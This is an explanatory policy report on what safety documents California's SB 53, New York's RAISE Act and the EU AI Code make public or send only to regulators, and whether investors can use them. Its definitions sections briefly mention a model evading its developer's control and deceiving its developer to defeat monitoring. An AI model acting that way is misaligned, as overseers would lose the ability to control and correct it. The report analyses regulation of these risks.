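# Whether frontier AI transparency laws give investors usable safety information

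## What investors need to know about safety, and the three regimes in brief

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Legislators fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks on its own, or escape its developer's control. California and New York have passed laws on these dangers, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. Under all three, developers document how they test their models and address the risks. They publish some of these documents and send others only to a government body.

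Legislators did not write these rules for investors. The findings in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) name the government and the public as needing the information, and another clause provides that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. A stock-market crash caused by a runaway model would therefore not, on its own, be a catastrophe under the law. Still, investors can read whatever the public can read, and many more people came to own part of these companies during 2026.

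### Who the investors are

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, and outsiders mostly invest through funding rounds. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion. Most of the money came from corporations. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it on condition that OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Other investors included venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital, the asset manager BlackRock, and two state-backed investors, MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore (Quartz, *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley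 history*, 2026). OpenAI also raised about $3 billion from private individuals through banks, according to Verdict.

The next round has gone less smoothly. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that OpenAI received a first $11 billion in early November at that valuation. On 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was still seeking the rest of the $20 billion it wanted and had put off its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. Until it lists, OpenAI's owners cannot sell their shares on a public market.

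Anthropic's owners range from private individuals to Amazon and Google. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, after an offering of $81.3 billion, which exceeded the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for private individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Amazon and Google together own 28%, and they also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

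Few of Anthropic's shareholders can do much about how it is run. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary investors who think Anthropic is careless have little hope of outvoting anyone, but they can sell their shares or decide not to buy any. They need good information to make either decision well.

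The other large developers are part of bigger businesses. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has merged with SpaceX, so anyone who bought SpaceX shares after the June listing bought into a frontier developer along with a rocket and satellite business. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have traded publicly for years and earn most of their money from advertising, software and cloud services. A poor safety result on one model has little financial effect on their shareholders unless it ends up damaging the whole company.

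The published documents matter most to investors who have no other way to get safety information. Before committing $30 billion, a corporation can ask to see test results, send its own engineers to talk to the developer's, and write a right to information into the contract, but a person who buys ten shares through a phone app can do none of this.

### Why safety bears on returns

Investors have a financial reason to want to know about safety, even if they don't care about it for its own sake. If a model causes serious harm, the people it injures may sue the developer under ordinary liability law. The two state laws add little to that liability. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of OpenAI's latest valuation. The larger losses come from the damage a safety failure does to the developer's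 business.

A bad test result could keep a flagship model off the market for a few months, delaying new income while the developer's costs continued. Anthropic, for example, has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. The company owes that money, an average of almost $6 billion a month, whether or not a new model goes on sale. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Regulators can cause the same delay, or a worse one, because the European Commission has had the power to order model recalls since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

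Customers can also leave. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to the end of September, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. These are mostly businesses, and a bank or hospital that loses confidence in one supplier's model can move its work to a rival's. Political risk is harder to quantify. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggested that AI had arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres make large gains in the US midterm elections, and an accident would presumably strengthen their case.

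The safest company is not necessarily the best investment. Testing costs money and delays products, and a careless rival may win customers for years before anything goes wrong. Limited liability also weakens shareholders' financial reason to care about safety, because they can lose only what they put in. A disaster that cost the public ten times what the company was worth would cost its owners only the company. Investors therefore have a real interest in safety information, but a smaller one than the public has in safety itself. On the day Anthropic listed, the worry The Korea Times found among investors was whether the spending on infrastructure would ever pay off.

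### Three tests of usable information

Call safety information usable if an investor can compare it between companies, check it, and receive it in time to act.

Investors can compare two developers' refusal rates only if both companies ran the same test under the same conditions, or described their tests closely enough for a reader to allow for the differences. Suppose developer A reports that its new model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and developer B reports 91%. If A's staff typed in two hundred blunt requests while B hired professionals to trick the model by any means they could think of, B's model may well be the safer one.

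Investors need someone outside the company to check its claims. An auditor can confirm a firm's cash balance with its bank, but a shareholder has no equivalent way to confirm a developer's claim that nobody could steal its model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work). That claim becomes verifiable if an independent team tries to steal the weights and reports how long it had and what the developer let it access.

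Safety information must also reach investors in time for them to act on it. Suppose a model causes an accident in June and a shareholder reads an accurate account of it the following March. If other people heard sooner, the price moved months ago and the account comes too late to help. How quickly investors need the information depends on when they can act. Anthropic's shareholders can sell on any trading day, so a delay of even a few days matters to them. OpenAI's backers make their main decision when a funding round is open, and a report that reaches them a week after they have wired the money may be of no practical use until their next chance to sell, which could be a year away.

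These tests are demanding, but the laws reflect some similar aims. The California Legislature found that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary to give government and the public, rather than investors specifically, "timely and accurate information", which is close to what these tests require.

### When a document tells an investor something

A document could pass all three tests and still be of little use to investors, because it helps them judge safety only to the extent that careful and careless companies would publish different things. Suppose every developer publishes a fully checkable statement, on time and in the same format, that it employs a safety team. If careless companies are as likely to employ safety teams as careful ones, investors can't use the statements to tell them apart.

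Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a company is careless are the probability that it is careless divided by the probability that it is careful. After a document appears, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(document | careless) ÷ P(document | careful)

Here P(document | careless) is the probability that a careless company would produce such a document, and P(document | careful) is the same probability for a careful company. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the document doesn't change the odds. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the document changes them.

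Suppose, using invented figures, that an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is careless, which makes the odds 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The developer then publishes an account of how it manages catastrophic risk, as would 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947, and multiplying the original odds by it gives new odds of about 0.237. Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves converts them to a probability of 0.237 ÷ 1.237, or about 19%. Reading the account, which may be a hundred pages long, has therefore lowered the investor's estimate by about one percentage point.

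Suppose instead that the developer passes an independent audit that 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones would pass. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or one third, so the odds that the company is careless fall from 0.25 to about 0.083, and the probability falls from 20% to about 8%. A failed audit would change the investor's estimate more. Careless companies fail 70% of the time and careful ones 10%, a ratio of 7, which would raise the probability from 20% to about 64%.

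While publication is voluntary, an investor learns something when a company stays silent. In the example, 10% of careless companies and 5% of careful ones stay silent, so silence doubles the odds that a company is careless and raises the investor's estimate from 20% to 33%. A disclosure law that compels everyone to publish pushes both publication rates towards 100%, so the investor then learns almost nothing from the fact that a company has published. The law can still make the content of the documents informative. A careless company ought to have worse results to report than a careful one, and its document will look different if the law requires it to report results and somebody is likely to catch a false one.

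Real companies are not simply careful or careless, and nobody has measured the percentages an investor would need to apply the rule. The rule is still useful because it leads investors to ask how easily a careless company could have produced the same page.

### The three regimes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The new bill left out, among other things, yearly audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such audits were the most useful kind of evidence in the example above. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect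 on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The Act covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish, report or follow its own framework.

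New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out rather different from California's law but ended up close to it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It can also write rules requiring further reporting or publication, which could matter to investors later. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation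 and $3 million for later ones. The Act gives private parties, including shareholders, no right to sue. Large developers that are privately held, such as OpenAI, must tell the office who owns 5% or more of the company.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no revenue test. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, could enforce the Act's duties only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025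 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's August 2025 list of companies that had signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two. Meta refused to sign; its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and may show that it does by other means, but an investor comparing it with Google or OpenAI cannot assume that it will have followed the same template.

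## What each regime publishes and what it sends only to government

The three regimes call for about a dozen kinds of safety document. Developers must publish only two outright, the frontier AI framework and the transparency report, both required by the state laws. Most of the others are regulator-only filings, which go to a government body and which the public has no right to read. These filings include the reports investors would probably most like to see, on accidents and on the risks of models a company is using but hasn't yet released.

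### The harms that the state laws cover

Almost every duty in the two state laws depends on the term "catastrophic risk", so its definition largely decides what investors will find in the documents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

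- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model made no material difference. New York's definition is the same.

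Much of what could cost a developer money falls outside these limits. If a model gave bad medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations and a hundred of them died, the developer might face ruinous lawsuits. But these laws would not require it to assess or report the danger, because there was no single incident and the model did none of the things on the list. Neither California nor New York counts lost share value. California legislators added that exclusion to their bill by amendment, according to a State Assembly analysis.

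A separate definition, of a "critical safety incident", determines which events a developer must report. It covers four situations:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and a death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

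Only the deception category can apply before anyone has come to harm. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to events that actually cause harm, which excluded events that matter to investors. Suppose thieves copy the weights of OpenAI's best model and sell them to a competitor. OpenAI would have lost control of its most valuable asset, but if nobody was hurt, it would not have to report the theft under either state law. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also covers a theft of weights that leads to a loss of property, but those reports are confidential too.

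### What California makes developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
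- applying safeguards when an assessment finds such a risk;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
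- governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers.

The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, but each developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties, and it could arguably comply by explaining that it hires them only in unusual cases. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act. This makes the framework's promises more useful to investors, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

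Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their justification for the change within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a commitment up to 30 days before telling the public. Investors can still compare the old and new versions and judge the company's reason for the change. They may need their own saved copy of the old version, since the Act doesn't require developers to leave earlier versions online.

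Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an existing one, no later than when it deploys the model. An investor could learn most of what the basic report contains from the developer's advertising: its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it.

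Large developers must also publish more useful material. They have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They may include these summaries in a longer document such as a system card, a report on capabilities and tests that many companies were publishing before the law required any disclosure.

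SB 53 requires only "summaries," so developers can largely choose how much detail to publish. A company might spend three months testing whether a model could help someone culture a dangerous virus, produce four hundred pages of results, and legally publish only a few paragraphs. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not name them or publish their conclusions. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it.

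A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the Act defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore spend six months using a powerful new model to write its own software and run its own experiments without having to publish a report on it. The published framework will describe in general terms how the company handles internal use, but investors have to wait for the model's release to learn about its particular risks.

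### Redactions

Developers may redact parts of either published document where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

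Some of these redactions are sensible. A full account of how a model helped a tester plan an attack would help real attackers, and investors don't need it. But a careless company can use the same grounds to remove a bad result. If a developer deletes two pages on biological weapons and explains that it withheld test details to protect public safety, an investor can tell that it ran a test, but not whether the model passed. Nobody has to approve the deletion in advance, and the Act doesn't require the developer to send the complete version to Cal OES. The state's Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, which is some deterrent to abuse but little help to an investor who has to decide now whether to buy shares.

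New York's redaction rules are the same in substance. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final Act only requires developers to keep the unredacted protocols.

### What only California officials receive

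The public documents leave a gap on internal use, but the state receives regular filings about it. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

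Developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Act doesn't require an account of the cause or of any repairs, though a developer that learns more may file an amended report. Members of the public can report incidents too, and Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs them and developers to the same confidential portal.

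Employees are the other source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the Act, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors will often know about complaints that shareholders have not heard about.

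The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports. The Legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

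The exemption lets the state refuse a request for a developer's incident report, but it doesn't bar the developer from publishing the report or showing it to a large investor that requires it as a condition of a deal.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. SB 53 does not expressly require these annual reports to be published, though anything sent to an entire legislature seems unlikely to stay private for long. Officials will anonymise and aggregate the information, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

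Such a report can inform investors about the industry without helping them choose between companies. Suppose there are six developers, and the report reveals only that one of them had a critical safety incident. An investor with no other information must assign each a probability of one in six. The report would have read the same whichever company had the incident, so in Bayesian terms its likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. It might reasonably make the investor more nervous about owning any AI company, but it would give no reason to sell Anthropic and buy Alphabet.

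### What New York adds

The published documents in New York will look much like California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The topics are identical, but New York's wording is slightly stronger. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. If New York's officials enforce the stronger wording, a company that writes one framework for both states will have to make it more detailed, and investors everywhere will be able to read it.

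The larger differences concern filings that investors won't see. A developer must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report can therefore be due well before the developer finishes investigating. Both states require developers to tell an authority about imminent danger within 24 hours.

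New York also has more control over the timing of summaries of risk from internal use. The state must agree to any departure from the three-month rule, while California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule. Current guidance sets New York's deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

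Both kinds of filing are confidential. The RAISE Act exempts them from New York's freedom of information law, including when officials pass them to another government body. The exemption for internal-use reports refers to section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like an error made when New York rearranged the text, since the equivalent cross-reference in California's law is correct. The error probably won't open the reports to the public, because section 1422 separately lets developers submit them confidentially. Morrison Foerster notes that New York has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

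### New York's register of developers

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. California has no similar requirement. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must include the company's names and addresses, its points of contact, and details of who owns it. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially.

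A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or who did at any time in the preceding five years. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth about $42.6 billion, so the list is likely to be short. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50% or more. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, well below that threshold.

It is unclear whether investors will be able to read these statements. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from freedom of information requests, but not disclosure statements. If someone requested OpenAI's, the state might release it or might withhold it under a general exemption in its freedom of information law, such as the one for trade secrets. Information about ownership is of little use to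 an investor for judging safety, but it could help a smaller backer of OpenAI see who has influence over the company.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), runs the portal. Developers fund the office's work through a levy.

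DIGIT's rule-making power could matter more to investors than anything now in the Act. The Act gives examples of what the office might add, including information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to publish a short account of each incident once the danger had passed would give investors information that neither state provides today. DIGIT can consider such a rule, but the Act does not require it to write one.

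From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must also produce an annual report. Like California's, it will contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, but it must also include relevant developments, any changes to the Act that DIGIT recommends, and anything else DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety. The broadcaster WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* described this as a public report. The Act requires DIGIT to send it to the governor, the legislature's leaders and the senior members of two committees, but contains no provision on publishing it.

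### The EU Code's fuller reports

The EU Code requires more detail than either state law, but most of it goes to the AI Office. The Code's safety and security chapter also covers somewhat different dangers. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The state laws have no direct equivalent for manipulation, and the Code doesn't use their threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

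Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the frontier AI framework but is more demanding in places. The signatory must define tiers of risk, at least some based on what a model can do, and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. That estimate would be valuable to investors because crossing a tier may force the company to add safeguards or delay a release. The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework and must reassess the framework at least once a year.

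The Model Report covers a single model in much more depth than a transparency report has to. The signatory describes the model and its capabilities, explains why it believes the risks are acceptable, and states under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It also documents how it tested the model and what safeguards it put in place. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can assess the results itself. It must attach available reports from independent external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why it didn't use any.

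Random samples make selective reporting harder. Suppose a developer claims that its model refused almost every request for help with a cyberattack. If two of the five samples show the model giving partial help, an official can ask why the developer scored them as refusals. An investor who sees only the published refusal rate can't check how the responses were scored.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version on time. Companies must update the report when they have reason to think their justification for releasing the model no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. Between releases, the AI Office should therefore have more recent information than investors get from a system card written on launch day.

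Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline for the initial report runs from the time the company learns that its model was, or probably was, involved, and it depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
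- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company must report again at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code covers the theft described earlier, in which someone copies OpenAI's weights and nobody is injured. OpenAI would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days, but would not have to report it to California or New York. Its investors would have no right to see the report under any of the three regimes.

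The Code's separate transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form, which records facts such as a model's size and architecture, the origins of its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. The AI Office and national authorities can obtain the relevant parts on request, and businesses that build products on the model receive some of the information. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the form but doesn't require them to. The AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training content, which may interest an investor worried about copyright claims but contains little about safety.

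### When the EU Code requires publication

Signatories have to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish this summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as at least as safe as a suitable reference model already on the market.

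The condition is hard to apply because it isn't obvious when publication is necessary to assess a risk. Outside researchers could argue that it nearly always is, since they can't look for errors in an assessment they haven't read. A company could answer that it has already sent the full report to the AI Office, whose job is to assess it. The signatory initially decides whether publication is necessary, and it isn't obliged to publish just to help investors.

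The condition may make little difference for the largest American developers, since SB 53 already requires them to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. It matters more for a company that the state laws don't cover. A European developer might train a model with five times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, which is only half of California's threshold. An investor in that company would have to rely on the Code's conditional duty, whatever the company volunteers, and the summary of its training data.

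Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. As in California, this restricts officials, not the company, so a signatory can still publish its Model Report or show it to an investor.

### Whether federal law will override the state laws

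The federal government could still replace the American part of this system. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, Mondaq reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress was struggling to agree on federal standards when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). By April 2026 the administration was promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace the states' rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. States have continued to act on their own. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, the National Law Review reported, and Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of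 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a broad enough federal statute could end the duty to publish frameworks and transparency reports as well as the confidential filings. Even without pre-emption, California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own. A developer that did so would still have to send New York copies of its reports, but SB 53 has no such requirement, so California's annual count of incidents could be incomplete.

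### The documents side by side

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| Document | Regime | Author | Recipient | Public? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Everyone, through the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
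| Transparency report | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Everyone, through the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | Before or at deployment |
| Summary of risk from internal use | SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Cal OES | No | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
| Summary of risk from internal use | RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | DIGIT | No | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule |
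| Critical safety incident report | SB 53 | Frontier developer | Cal OES | No | 15 days from discovery |
| Critical safety incident report | RAISE Act | Frontier developer | DIGIT | No | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Notice of imminent danger | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Police or another appropriate authority | No duty to publish | 24 hours from discovery of the danger |
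| Employee's report of danger or violation | SB 53 | Employee who works on incident risk | Attorney General, among others | No | Any time |
| Annual report on incidents | SB 53 | Cal OES | Legislature and Governor | No express duty to publish; anonymised | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| Annual report on employees' reports | SB 53 | Attorney General | Legislature and Governor | No express duty to publish; anonymised | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
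| Annual report on incidents and model safety | RAISE Act | DIGIT | Governor and senior legislators | No express duty to publish; incident data anonymised | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | DIGIT | List of filers public; access to ownership details unclear | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change |
| Safety and Security Framework | EU Code | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office | Summary only, and only if necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | Within five business days of confirmation |
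| Model Report | EU Code | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office | Summary only, on the same condition | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Serious-incident report | EU Code | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Two to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm |
| Model Documentation Form | EU Code | Signatory | AI Office and national authorities on request; parts go to businesses building on the model | Encouraged, not required | Ready when the model goes on the market |

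## Three views of what the laws offer investors

Debate over SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code is mostly about what the rules do for the public or for governments. Investors seldom come up, except in proposals for independent audits, but most of the arguments readily apply to them too. These arguments support three views. The disclosure view is that the published documents are already useful. The government view is that the rules exist mainly to inform officials, so investors get only what officials don't keep confidential. The audit view is that outsiders will get little from the documents until independent experts check them against a common standard.

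### "Trust but verify"

One report influenced all three views. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to advise California on what to do instead. Their working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which recommended an approach called "trust but verify".

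Developers know far more about their own models than anyone else does, so government trusts them to decide how to test a model and which safeguards to use, and requires them to explain their decisions in public. Verification means giving other people ways to check whether the explanations are true. Bommasani and colleagues suggested third-party evaluations, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and a system for reporting accidents.

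SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification because legislators dropped the audits. The three views differ on who should do the verifying. On the disclosure view, anyone who reads the documents can help. On the government view, officials should do it. On the audit view, it requires professionals with access to a company's private records, and too few of them are doing it.

The three views are compatible. Someone can think that the documents help investors a little now, help governments more, and would help everyone much more after an audit. The people behind the views also overlap. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also co-wrote the main paper in favour of auditing, and his fellow lead writer Scott Singer went on to lead Carnegie's work on SB 53.

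### The disclosure view

Before SB 53, developers largely chose what to tell the public about catastrophic risk. An index that Bommasani and colleagues cite gave 14 developers average scores in 2024 of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about safeguards. The new law requires every large developer to address the same ten subjects and review what it wrote each year, and a developer can be sued if it doesn't do what it said it would.

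According to Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his bill would write into law promises that companies had already made voluntarily, to "boost trust and accountability" and put developers on an equal footing.

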